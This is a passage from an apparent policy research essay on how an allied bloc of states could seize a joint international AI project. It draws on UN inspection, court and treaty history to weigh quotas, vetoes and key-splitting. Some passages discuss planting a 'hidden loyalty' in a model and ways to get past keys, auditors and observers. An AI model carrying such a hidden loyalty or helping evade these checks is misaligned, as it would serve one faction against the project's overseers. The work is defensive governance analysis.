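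His evidence has limits here, because dissents reveal bias only when judges disagree, and human-rights complaints rarely affect an ally's military power. *Impartiality US Influence In International Trade Courts*, a later paper on appellate judges at the World Trade Organization, notes that it is still unclear whether states can exert influence through international judges.

A powerful country can put pressure on an ally's nationals. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and criticised rulings he had taken part in. After that, any judge who wanted to be reappointed had to consider Washington's opinion as well as their own government's. The most powerful member of a joint project would have the same influence over every country's staff if it could block their promotions.

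The studies of the two courts give little support to the idea that officials help their countries' allies unprompted. But a bloc could capture the project without such help. If Verran persuades Marsk's government, the Marsk official only has to be loyal to Marsk. The studies provide little evidence about this route, because they measure how judges voted and not what happened when one government asked another to instruct its judge.

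### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

Judges and commissioners do most of their work without handling military secrets, but the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq handled many, and their own governments used the inspectors to obtain more.

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, in 1991 after the Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, chaired it until 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, replaced him. Charles Duelfer, an American, served as deputy to both.

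Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and kept paying them. UNSCOM had little money, and most of the people who knew enough about these weapons worked for governments. UNSCOM also relied on governments for aerial photographs, intelligence and codebreaking.

Iraq's most trusted security forces helped to hide banned weapons and documents, so UNSCOM began listening to their communications. American and UN officials described the operation to the Washington Post, in an 8 January 1999 article that Klevnas reposted to a mailing list. Inspectors secretly installed listening equipment, and for nearly three years the United States occasionally used it to monitor coded radio messages between the forces closest to Saddam Hussein. In 1996 and 1997 the equipment was ordinary commercial equipment. Scott Ritter, an American who led UNSCOM's investigation of Iraqi concealment, later wrote that British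 specialists did much of the early listening.

According to Vest and Madsen (1999), the United States took over UNSCOM's intelligence work in the spring of 1998, or possibly earlier. They argue that it did so mainly to get information for future bombing rather than to help the inspectors.

Unlike the radio monitoring, an operation that came to light in March 1999 had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians who installed and operated equipment for UNSCOM hid antennas inside it. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that the antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units.

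If that account is right, the nationality of UNSCOM's leaders hardly mattered, because the United States had its own technicians with access to the equipment and didn't need the Swedish or the Australian chairman to agree. A list of critical roles at UNSCOM that included only senior managers would have missed the people who did the spying. An AI project would have similar jobs, such as maintaining the servers or writing the software that records who has copied the weights.

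### How the spying came out

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe broke the story on 6 January 1999. Arms Control Today traced both reports to sources in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. In an article published that day, Gellman (1999) reported that some of what reached Annan drew on classified American information that had come through intermediaries. For his March report, Gellman relied on US government employees and on documents about the classified operation.

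Americans therefore helped to expose what other Americans had done. This gives some hope that staff will resist a seizure by their own government, but the hidden antennas had already been in use for years. The public learned about them only after UNSCOM had left Iraq. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and never returned.

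The US government soon admitted part of the story. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported on 7 January that officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspections. The same day's New York Times, quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*, reported officials as saying that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. So it is fairly safe to conclude that the United States collected intelligence through UNSCOM and that some inspection team members worked for American intelligence.

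Several other points remain in dispute:

- **What UNSCOM knew.** After the March report, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. He refused to say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Butler denied that UNSCOM had facilitated spying at all, in a January interview that the Institute for Public Accuracy quotes.
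- **What the intelligence was for.** Time described the allegation that American spies had used UNSCOM to gather information for targeting Saddam Hussein. American officials replied that they had spied only to help the inspectors. They also denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow him.
- **What Annan knew.** The Washington Post reported that he had convincing evidence of the eavesdropping. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had told senior staff he knew nothing about it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*.
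- **How many agents took part.** Vest and Madsen point out that the New York Times described one CIA spy with an automated listening device, while Time described several military intelligence operatives planting bugs.
- **Whether other countries did the same.** Vest and Madsen say that countries doing business with Iraq, notably France and Russia, also used inspectors as spies.

If the claim about France and Russia is true, UNSCOM's staff were divided among several governments with conflicting aims. That would have made it easier for each government to spy but harder for them all to join one plot.

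British and American specialists both worked on the radio monitoring, apparently with the approval of UNSCOM's leaders, but no ally is known to have helped the Americans with the hidden antennas. The Americans may not have asked anyone, since they already had the access they needed.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its first chairman was Hans Blix, another Swede. UNMOVIC's designers tried to weaken the ties between inspectors and governments in three ways.

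The new inspectors had UN contracts, and the UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. The Security Council's resolution placed them under Article 100. Iraq had accused UNSCOM's inspectors of being spies because they stayed on their governments' payrolls, according to a Boston Globe article quoted by FAIR, an American media watchdog. The new contracts removed that particular complaint.

Recruitment changed as well. The resolution told Blix to hire from the broadest possible geographical base, an aim the UN secretariat pursues with target ranges for each country. UNMOVIC chose and trained its own candidates instead of accepting whomever a government offered. Critics objected that it lost experienced UNSCOM staff as a result.

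Blix also tried to make intelligence flow in one direction. Governments could send UNMOVIC tips about where to look, but he refused to give them inspection findings in exchange. Very few people inside UNMOVIC handled the tips. The official in charge of them was James Corcoran, a former senior officer in Canada's intelligence service, so even after the reforms, the person who received governments' secrets came from a Five Eyes country. That probably made the American and British services more willing to share, but an official from outside the alliance would have added another independent party.

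UNMOVIC inspected Iraqi sites from November 2002 until March 2003. The American and British governments were certain that Iraq had banned weapons, but Blix reported that he had found no stockpiles and asked for more time. His inspectors evidently didn't produce the findings those governments wanted. No infiltration of UNMOVIC like that of UNSCOM has become public. But UNMOVIC's inspections lasted less than four months, and UNSCOM's hidden antennas stayed secret for about three years.

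A UN contract changes who pays an inspector, but not her family ties, her citizenship or her plans for a later career. The reforms dealt more with people than with equipment. Even an honest inspector from a neutral country would have missed the antennas unless someone had asked her to look inside the equipment. A joint AI project would likewise need staff, whatever their nationality, who can check the hardware and the training code for themselves.

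### From budgets and inspections to a seizure

Joining a seizure is a much more serious act than any of these cases. A commissioner who sends money to his own farmers breaks no law and may be popular at home. A judge who votes for the country that appointed her can usually find a respectable legal argument. An official who steals the weights risks a long prison sentence and might help create a government that no longer needs her. Most people who would do their country a small favour would probably refuse to do this. The rates from courts and budgets are therefore better treated as upper limits on how often an ordinary official would agree if a government openly asked her to join a seizure.

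But governments wouldn't always have to ask openly. UNSCOM's technicians could believe they were serving their country against a dictator, and their daily work looked much the same with or without the antennas. A government might tell an engineer that she is making a backup copy for national security, or ask an auditor to delay a report for a week, which feels much less like treason. For requests like these, the UNSCOM evidence is probably more relevant than the evidence from courts.

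The average official's behavior is also a poor guide if governments fill the posts themselves, because a government that wants to seize the project can send people it already trusts, years before it needs them. The Americans who worked as technicians for UNSCOM, for example, were not a random sample of Americans.

Once a plot is under way, nationality may matter less than who seems to be winning. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the same side as everyone else, because the worst outcome is fighting each other. An official from Quill might go along with Verran if she believes it already controls the data centre, and an official from Verran might refuse to help if she expects the plot to fail. A government behind a plot could therefore gain support just by looking successful, and a quick public warning from the other members might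 reduce its support, even among its own staff.

With some invented numbers, it is possible to compare officials from different countries. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Marsk's government joins Verran's plot. If it does, its official obeys 40% of the time. If it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance that Verran can bribe or persuade her. Her overall chance of helping is then

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%.

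An official from Verran, whose government has already decided to join, would help 40% of the time, and one from Quill, whose government would never join, would help 5% of the time. The Marsk official is therefore a better check than an official from Verran but a much worse one than an official from Quill. The danger is lower than it would be if she were part of the bloc, but higher than if she were fully independent.

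An official picked by Marsk's government might obey it 90% of the time, about as often as an ad hoc judge sides with the country that appointed her. The chance that she helps Verran would then rise to 47.5%. That is almost as high as the chance that Marsk's government joins, so she adds hardly any protection beyond the chance that the government itself refuses. If the project chose its own Marsk official for her independence, and she would obey only 10% of the time, the chance that she helps Verran would fall to 7.5%. In this example, who chooses the official matters more than whether she comes from Marsk or Verran.

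## Do nationality quotas add independent parties?

If officials sometimes act for their governments, a joint AI project could limit how many come from an allied bloc. A nationality quota does this by setting a minimum or maximum share of posts for nationals of a state or group of states. The quota adds an independent party only if the bloc would need help from somebody outside it to seize the project, and most quotas don't guarantee that.

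### Four kinds of quota

- **A cap per state** limits the share of posts that nationals of any one country can hold.
- **A cap per bloc** limits the share that a group of allies can hold between them.
- **A minimum for outsiders** guarantees a share of posts to nationals of states that don't belong to the bloc.
- **A quota by grade or function** applies one of these limits separately to each level of seniority, or to each kind of work, such as security or audit.

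A cap on each state's share of posts does little to limit an alliance, because every ally has its own allowance. If the cap is c and the bloc has m states, the bloc can fill a share s of the posts whenever m × c is at least s. With a 20% cap, the Five Eyes could fill every post (5 × 20% = 100%). Even a 4% cap would let NATO's 32 members fill them all, since 32 × 4% is 128%.

Lowering the cap on each nationality's share of posts helps only up to a point. If a project with n members fills all its posts with their nationals, the cap can't be below 1/n, so a bloc of m members can always hold at least m/n of the posts. In Forethought's plan for nine founding countries, the lowest workable cap would be 11.1%, which would still let the Five Eyes hold 56% of the posts. A cap is more useful against a single member, because it would stop the United States from staffing the whole project with Americans.

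A cap per bloc counts the allies together. In the invented project, a 40% cap on Verran, Tole, Marsk and Fenn combined would leave at least 60% of the posts for Ister, Quill and Osmar. A 60% minimum for outsiders has the same effect if every post is filled and every country is clearly either in the bloc or outside it.

The two rules can treat a country differently when its status is unclear. A cap needs a list of the bloc's members, so a state that joins the project later counts as an outsider until somebody adds it to the list. A minimum can instead use a list of approved outsiders, which is safer because a new state doesn't count until somebody has checked its ties. Even then, all the outsiders could come from Osmar, and they might add only one independent party however many there are.

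### Total staff and critical posts

Two hypothetical projects have 1,000 staff each. The first hires 200 people from outside the allied bloc, but allies hold every critical role, so a seizure needs only one independent party, the bloc. The second hires 20 outsiders, but one of them holds a key that any seizure would require, so a seizure needs two independent parties, the bloc and that person.

A quota on total staff gives some protection if the project fills its critical roles without regard to nationality. If there are five such roles and 20% of staff come from outside the bloc, the chance that allies get all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 2% outsiders, it is about 90%. But a government planning a seizure won't leave these appointments to chance, and an outsider in one of the five roles helps only if the plotters can't do without that role.

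Quotas by grade can fail in the same way. A project could give half of its director posts to outsiders but put them in charge of only personnel, buildings and translation.

Even a quota on critical roles may not be enough. In the invented project, four officials hold critical roles apart from the keys: an administrator from Tole and the heads of security (from Quill), training (from Verran) and audit (from Marsk). If a new rule reserved half of these posts for outsiders, the project could comply by replacing the Tole administrator with someone from Osmar. Verran and Marsk would still run training and audit, so the bloc could still plant a hidden loyalty without anyone else's help.

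### The UN's desirable ranges

The UN has set targets for the nationalities of its Secretariat staff since 1948. Article 101(3) of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the most important considerations in hiring. It also requires the UN to give due regard to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible".

Each member state has a "desirable range", which guides recruiters but doesn't reserve any particular post. The United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) explains the formula, which has had the same weights since 1988. It starts from a base figure B, roughly the number of posts that count, and calculates a midpoint for each of the 193 members:

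midpoint = 0.40 × B ÷ 193 + 0.55 × B × (share of the regular budget) + 0.05 × B × (share of population)

The range extends 15% either side of the midpoint, or 4.8 posts if that is more, and its upper limit is at least 14. At the end of 2017, B was 3,600, so every state got about 7.5 posts for being a member. A state that paid 10% of the budget and had 2% of the population would have got another 198 for its contribution and 3.6 for its population, giving it a midpoint of about 209 and a range of about 178 to 240.

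The ranges cover professional and higher posts funded by the regular budget, except language posts. In 2024 the UN added posts in its special political missions and peacekeeping operations, which helped raise the total from 3,813 to 5,127. Many of these were vacant. The Secretariat had 35,231 staff at the end of that year, and only about one in nine held a post that counted towards the ranges.

On that date, according to the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), 17 states had no nationals in these posts, 31 had too few, 123 were within their ranges and 22 were above them. China was furthest below its minimum, by 258 people, followed by Japan (122) and the United States (113). The American shortfall had been 26 a year earlier and grew mostly because the extra posts raised the minimum.

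By November 2025, 19 states were unrepresented and 25 underrepresented, according to the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries. These numbers may have changed again, because the UN's 2026 budget largely follows a proposal to cut almost 19% of staff posts (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*).

The ranges are fairly weak limits. According to the United Nations, 28 of the 104 people it recruited from outside for these posts in 2024 came from states already above their ranges, while 35 came from unrepresented or underrepresented states. In February 2026 the UN's advisory committee on budgets complained that the Secretariat had not reported senior managers' progress towards their geographical targets, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026).

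A bigger problem for preventing bloc capture is that the formula does not account for alliances. Canada had 108 nationals in these posts, above its limit of 98. Britain had 141, within its range of 115 to 156, while the United States was well below its minimum. These three Five Eyes members had three different statuses, none of which shows how many posts the Five Eyes held in total.

The formula also gives more posts to states that contribute more money. Suppose the four allies in the invented project cover 80% of its costs and have half of the members' combined population. Under the UN's weights, their midpoints would add up to 69% of the posts, and the four could hold about 80% without any state exceeding its range.

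A junior analyst also counts as much as the head of a department. In 2005 and 2010 the UN considered weighting posts by salary, which would have made senior posts count for more, but didn't adopt the idea.

### Who gets the senior posts at the UN

Novosad and Werker's *Who Runs the International System* examines the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over about 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic states were the most overrepresented relative to their size. Democracies, countries that invested more in diplomacy, and economic and military powers got more senior posts, even after the analysis allowed for the UN's duty to hire competent and honest people.

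All five Nordic states now belong to NATO. A project that defined its bloc as the Five Eyes could fill the posts reserved for outsiders with Danes and Norwegians, and all its senior staff would still come from the United States or its allies.

Novosad and Werker also found that countries tend to keep the posts they have. American influence had declined, but the Secretariat was still more pro-American than the world as a whole. The study covers only who held the posts, so we can't learn from it how many would have helped an ally break the rules. It does show that national targets can coexist for decades with senior staff who lean towards one side.

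Some UN departments have had leaders from the same country for years. France has traditionally led peacekeeping, the United States political affairs and Russia counter-terrorism, while Britain has led humanitarian affairs, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). So the United States can be 113 people short of its minimum and still hold one of the most important jobs.

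A joint AI project could easily develop similar customs. If an American always ran security, every annual report could list the United States as underrepresented on the staff while it still controlled the function it needed. Dividing departments among rivals gives some protection against a plot only if the plot requires more than one department.

### Who counts as an outsider?

Any quota aimed at a bloc needs a list of its members, and governments will argue about the list. Canada might resent a rule that treats its officials as extensions of the United States. Alliances also change. Sweden was neutral when its diplomat Rolf Ekéus chaired UNSCOM, but it now belongs to NATO. States can also drift out of a bloc, since Novosad and Werker link the decline in American influence at the UN to a growing ideological distance between the United States and its early allies.

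The project could define the bloc by something anyone can check, such as membership of a defence treaty, and review the list every few years. This would be less insulting than judging each government's loyalty, but it would miss informal ties. The review might also achieve little. The UN has repeatedly discussed changing the weights in its formula, but they are still the same as in 1988. If the allies can block changes to the list, they can keep a new ally off it.

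A second outsider gives some protection against the project misjudging a country. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the project has misjudged an outsider's country and she will do whatever the bloc wants, and that otherwise she has a 10% chance of joining a seizure. Her overall chance of joining is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%. If a seizure needs two such people from different countries, and the two cases are independent, the chance that both join is about 14%.

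Individuals can be as hard to classify as countries. An engineer might be born in Osmar, study in Verran and become a citizen there while keeping her first passport. UN staff rules recognise only one nationality per person, and when someone has several, the secretary-general decides which country she is most closely associated with. A similar rule in an AI project would let a manager who favours the bloc record a dual national loyal to it as a citizen of a country outside it.

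A stricter rule would count dual nationals as members of the bloc if any of their passports came from it. This would exclude some independent people, but that matters less if the rule applies to only a few posts. Former nationals are harder to classify, because someone who gave up a Verran passport last year probably still has family and friends there. Passports also don't show other ties, such as where someone studied, which Kharitonova and Bunina (2025) examined alongside nationality for the UN's senior officials. A project could ask about such ties when it fills a critical role, but a formal quota on education, birthplace and family would soon become unworkable.

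### Merit and the supply of AI researchers

Quotas can force a project to pass over its best candidate, especially when the pool of eligible candidates is small. The United Nations reports that, between 2020 and 2024, its posts that counted towards the ranges attracted an average of 175 applications each. Of these, 29 came from underrepresented states and only about one from unrepresented states. A project that reserved a post for one small country might have nobody suitable to choose from. Reserving it for anyone outside the bloc would leave a much larger pool.

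This problem is worse in AI because relatively few countries produce most of the leading researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. About 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. These figures are four years old, and they show where people studied, which isn't always the same as their nationality.

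The Oxford memo on "AI bridge powers" linked 87 leading researchers to countries outside the United States and China. That number looks more encouraging, but it includes people from Britain, Canada, France and other American allies. The number from outside both China and the alliances is presumably much smaller. A strict minimum for outsiders across all research staff would therefore be expensive, or would mean hiring many Chinese nationals, whose government the bloc might regard as a rival.

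A quota on a few functions avoids most of this drawback. In the invented project, an outsider in charge of either training or audit is enough to add a party. The project can hire the best person in the world to run training and find an outsider to run the audit, who must be careful and technically competent but need not be a famous researcher. Holding a key to the weights requires even less technical skill. But an auditor who doesn't understand the training process would be easy to deceive, so the project can lower its standards only so far.

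### When a quota raises the count

To add an independent party, the quota has to put an outsider on every route that the bloc could otherwise complete alone. In the invented project, an auditor from Osmar does this. Raising the number of independent parties from two to three would require a second outsider, who decides independently of the first, on every route that now needs only one.

If several people share a function, outsiders need enough seats to block a decision. Suppose three auditors replace the head of audit, and any two of them can approve a model. Reserving one seat for an outsider adds nothing, because two auditors from the bloc can outvote her. The project would have to give outsiders two of the seats or require all three auditors to approve.

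The project also has to plan for vacancies. At the end of 2024, 17.7% of posts in the UN system were vacant, largely because of hiring restrictions. If the auditor from Osmar resigns and her deputy from Marsk takes over, the bloc controls the audit until somebody appoints a successor. To prevent this, the project could appoint a deputy from another country outside the bloc or stop approving models while the post is empty. Stopping approvals is safer, but it would let anyone involved in the appointment delay the project by holding up the appointment.

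It also matters who picks the outsider. If Verran can choose among all of Osmar's nationals, it will probably find one who sympathises with it, and it may be able to make the same choice indirectly by refusing security clearance to everyone else. It would be better for the outside members, or a panel on which the bloc has no majority, to appoint her. She also needs direct access to the training code and the records of who has copied the weights, because her signature is of little use if the allies decide what she sees.

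Forethought's plan leaves daily business to the United States. Reserving two or three posts is modest enough to fit that design, but the founders would have to change the plan so that appointing people to those posts, dismissing them, or abolishing the posts counts as a major decision.

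## What does a rival state in a critical role add, and what does it cost?

An outsider in a critical role protects the project only if she would refuse to help the bloc capture it. If she comes from a neutral state, her government might tell her to cooperate in return for money or protection. A rival government expects to lose if the bloc gains control, so it has a much stronger reason to refuse. If the United States leads the project, the obvious rival is China.

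A rival state also has reasons to obstruct the project even when nobody is trying to seize it. Its powers within the project determine how much it can protect or obstruct the work.

### Three grades of involvement

In the invented project, Osmar is Verran's rival. Osmar's official could be an observer, who can raise the alarm; a co-holder, whose consent the project needs; or an operator, who can halt a function alone.

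If there is an observer from Osmar, the bloc has to deceive her, silence her or finish the seizure before anyone responds to her warning. It could show her false records, for example, or keep her away from the code where it plants a hidden loyalty. Her presence doesn't change the number of parties who must agree to the seizure.

Other governments may also ignore the observer, because Osmar has an obvious motive to invent a seizure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a seizure is under way in a given year. The observer reports a real seizure 90% of the time, and in 10% of the other years she raises a false alarm to slow the project down. Only about 8% of her alarms would then be real. Her warning is much more useful if she can show other governments the original records, or if an observer from a neutral country reports the same thing.

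Osmar already holds one of the seven keys to the weights, but any five keys are enough, so the bloc can do without Osmar's. To make Osmar's participation necessary, the project could split the decryption key into two numbers that add up to it. Osmar would get one number, and any four of the other six governments could reconstruct the other.

Giving Osmar a critical role doesn't change the smallest number of parties needed for capture, because the bloc still needs one outsider. The benefit, which that number doesn't measure, is that the outsider now has to be Osmar. If Ister and Quill each have an independent 10% chance of agreeing and Osmar has a 1% chance, the bloc's chance of finding a willing partner falls from about 20% to 1%.

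The bloc might still get around Osmar's key by copying the weights from a running machine, inventing an emergency that frightens Osmar too, or bribing the person who holds the key. A rival's national in a senior post can also be working for the other side, as Arkady Shevchenko was when he spied for the CIA while serving as a Soviet official at the UN.

An operator from Osmar might be able to stop a training run or cut the power to the data centre. She adds a party to every route to capture that relies on her function, including routes that the project's designers never thought of. However, she has to notice a seizure and act in time to stop it, whereas a co-holder can prevent one by doing nothing. The bloc could also lock her out of the control room, or move the weights to a building that she can't switch off. To guard against a lockout, the project could require her daily permission for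 its computers to keep running, so that locking her out would halt the project within a day.

Letting Osmar's official run training would be risky, because she could plant a loyalty to Osmar in the model. The safest posts to give a rival are those that let it inspect, refuse or stop work on the model, but not build it.

### Expelling the rival before acting

A bloc that can't get the rival's consent might be able to expel the rival. If any five of the seven governments can expel a member, Verran's bloc needs only Ister's help to expel Osmar. Once Osmar is gone, the same five governments can change the rules and release the weights, so the bloc and Ister can carry out the seizure even if Osmar is hostile.

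If decryption mathematically requires Osmar's number, expelling Osmar doesn't unlock the existing weights. But the bloc can wait for the project to train a better model, which will probably happen before long, and the remaining members can issue that model's keys without Osmar.

The project could prevent the bloc from expelling the rival by requiring every outside member to agree. It could also require that if the rival is expelled, the function it was guarding stay halted until another outsider takes over. UNSCOM, the UN's weapons inspectorate in Iraq, did something similar in November 1997. When Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors, the chairman withdrew nearly all the others rather than continue without them. Iraq let the Americans return about a week later.

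Iraq had a reason to give way because it wanted the UN to lift sanctions. A bloc about to seize superintelligence might not care whether the other inspectors left. Still, the rest of the world would know from their departure that something was wrong. The drawback of making a rival hard to expel is that the project can't easily remove one that is spying on it.

### The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan

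In 1946 the United States offered the Soviet Union a place in an international nuclear authority, but without a veto. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The authority would have owned or managed every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the Baruch Plan in July. The authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States clearly had the majority, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). The commission's vote that December gives this complaint some support. Ten members approved the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, the New York Herald Tribune reported in an article included in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

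The ten included the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, all now members of the Five Eyes. If only those four had voted as a bloc, a majority of seven would have required the bloc and three other governments, or up to four independent parties. If all ten followed Washington, as the Soviet Union feared, a majority required only one independent party, the United States.

Baruch opposed a veto because a government that broke the rules could use it to escape punishment. The commission's report, quoted in a document from the National Library of New Zealand, gave no government a veto over the control agency's work. Both sides had a reasonable argument, since a hostile majority could have interfered with Soviet industry and a Soviet veto could have protected a secret bomb. A joint AI project can avoid part of this dilemma by giving the rival a veto over releasing or changing the AI, but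 not over investigations.

Gromyko's alternative was to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram. Only the United States had atomic weapons then, so it would have given up its advantage before knowing whether controls worked.

The dispute ended in deadlock and restrained no one. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to the United Nations record, a delegate complained in a later General Assembly debate that very few new elements had emerged since that October.

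A veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. A government may object to a voting rule when it would really prefer to build the technology itself.

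### Khrushchev's three officials

The Soviet Union later sought a veto inside the UN's administration. In September 1960, Khrushchev proposed replacing the secretary-general with three officials who would have had to agree before acting.

His proposal followed a dispute about the Congo, where the UN had sent troops. Earlier that month the country's president had dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whom the Soviet Union supported. Andrew Cordier, an American temporarily in charge of the UN operation, closed the airports and the capital's radio station. Cordier said he wanted to prevent violence, but the closures mostly hurt Lumumba, since the president could still broadcast from a friendly country across the river.

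Cordier held a critical role, and his decision helped the side that his own government preferred. A Soviet official sharing the role could have stopped him. But the UN would then have needed Soviet and American agreement for urgent decisions in every crisis, even when the two countries backed opposite sides.

Most non-aligned governments refused to support the proposal, and it never took effect, so there is no record of how often the three officials would have deadlocked. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in 1961, his successor, U Thant, agreed to consult a group of advisers that included an American and a Soviet official. None of the advisers had a veto, so the Soviet official's role was closer to an observer's than to the share of the office the Soviet Union had asked for.

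### Canada, Poland and India in Vietnam

The 1954 Geneva agreements, which ended France's war in Vietnam and divided the country, put rivals on the same commission. Canada came from the Western side, Poland from the communist side, and neutral India chaired it. Their officers inspected ports, airfields and border areas together.

The commission could make most recommendations with two of its three votes, but it needed unanimity on violations that might restart the war, such as one army entering the other's zone. If the members couldn't agree, they sent majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva conference.

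The commission helped supervise the separation of the armies in its first year. It lost most of its influence as relations between North and South worsened. In a 1962 report, India and Canada found that North Vietnam had sent arms and fighters to the South, and that the South had accepted more American military aid than the agreement allowed. Poland dissented from the findings against the North. In February 1965, India and Poland reported on American and South Vietnamese air attacks against the North. Canada objected because the report omitted the North's aggression.

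Canada and Poland each tended to defend their own side, which left India with the deciding vote. Something similar could happen in an AI project whose audit panel has one bloc official, one rival and one neutral. If any two can approve a model, the bloc has to persuade only the neutral auditor, and the rival can't block approval. The rival can still publish a minority report, and a finding that all three sign would be unusually credible.

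The commission acted as a check but also deadlocked, and the check was weak because the commission couldn't force anyone to comply. After the 1962 report, the United States increased its military aid and North Vietnam continued to send troops. The commission lasted until 1973, long after it had lost control of the truce it was supervising.

### Four powers and a prison

From 1947, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union jointly ran Spandau prison in West Berlin, which held seven Nazi leaders sentenced at Nuremberg. The countries took monthly turns guarding it, and its four directors had to agree on every important decision.

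This arrangement was durable. In 1948 the Soviet Union walked out of the Allied council that governed Germany, and it blockaded West Berlin for most of the following year, but the four powers kept taking turns at Spandau.

The unanimity rule was an effective check on releases. After 1966 the only prisoner was Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy. The three Western powers came to favour releasing him because of his age, but the Soviet Union refused. Hess stayed in the prison until he died in 1987, aged 93, and the Allies then demolished it.

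For anyone who wanted to free Hess, this was a deadlock. The powers could agree on less contentious cases, and they released three other prisoners early because of poor health. The rule worked as a check mainly because prisoners stayed locked up by default and running the prison took few new decisions. Keeping unused model weights locked up would be similar, but a project that trains new models every few months would need agreement much more often.

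The Soviet veto also depended on Western restraint. Spandau was in the British sector, and Western soldiers guarded it for nine months of the year, so they could have let Hess out. But that would have harmed relations over Berlin just to free one old man. A government that hosts an AI data centre would have much more to gain from ignoring a rival's veto.

### American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's agreement

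*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that gives the United States and China vetoes over each other, although it would halt the development of superintelligence instead of setting up a joint project. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks nobody is on track to make superintelligence safe.

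The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either can refuse. Even if every American ally acted as one bloc with the United States, the bloc couldn't approve a run without China's inspector.

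The United States and China would also be the first two members of an executive council. All the council's proactive decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The council could invite other governments to its discussions as observers and give them sensitive information.

These vetoes also apply to some protective measures. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities in a model, but as the draft stands, either government could apparently veto that order, even for its own training run. The council also has to approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. If this counts as a proactive decision, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. Each government might still discover a violation through its own intelligence, but it might not be able to stop it.

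Scher and colleagues do provide for emergencies. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, on unmonitored groups of chips and on research. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the council's approval. A joint project could use a similar rule for restrictions on its AI. The rule should not cover releases of the weights, because nobody could recall the copies after 30 days.

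### Naming the governments that must agree

Rule-enforcing chips could give a rival state a veto that doesn't depend on a council respecting it. Aarne and Petrie call the chips' built-in controls flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and compare two ways of deciding which governments must sign a new rule.

A treaty could name a few major states or blocs as approvers, and manufacturers would build the approvers' cryptographic keys into every chip. A new rule would need signatures from all of them. Alternatively, the treaty could require a supermajority of *k* out of *n* votes, so a state would need *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a rule by itself.

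Colluding states could outvote a major state with fewer votes than that, perhaps to make it share its AI technology. Because major states would probably insist on a veto, Aarne and Petrie mostly analyse named approvers. Smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a stake in the system, but they would count as a single independent party.

A disadvantage of requiring every named state's approval is that the least cautious state sets the level of risk. If China wants to ban a dangerous training method and the United States doesn't, the ban fails. Adding approvers would make this worse, because any of them could block a ban.

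Supermajority voting can restrain one reckless or domineering state. Governments might accept it if none knows which of them will be outvoted, particularly if small-scale computing always remains legal on their chips. But guaranteeing this minimum is technically difficult, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being permanently banned from frontier research.

When allies hold most of the votes, a supermajority they can form on their own offers little protection against capture by their bloc. Requiring a rival's approval is better for decisions that can't be reversed, such as releasing the model's weights. A supermajority vote is better for safety restrictions, because a rival with a veto could block them to gain an advantage.

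### Delay, bargaining and sabotage

A rival's veto does the most harm in an emergency. If hackers break into the data centre, the project might need to move the weights within hours, and Osmar's government might take days to reply or welcome the delay. The project can handle some emergencies by requiring everyone's consent to release the AI but letting any one government stop it. That rule doesn't help when the project needs to use its AI quickly, for example to defend members against another AI.

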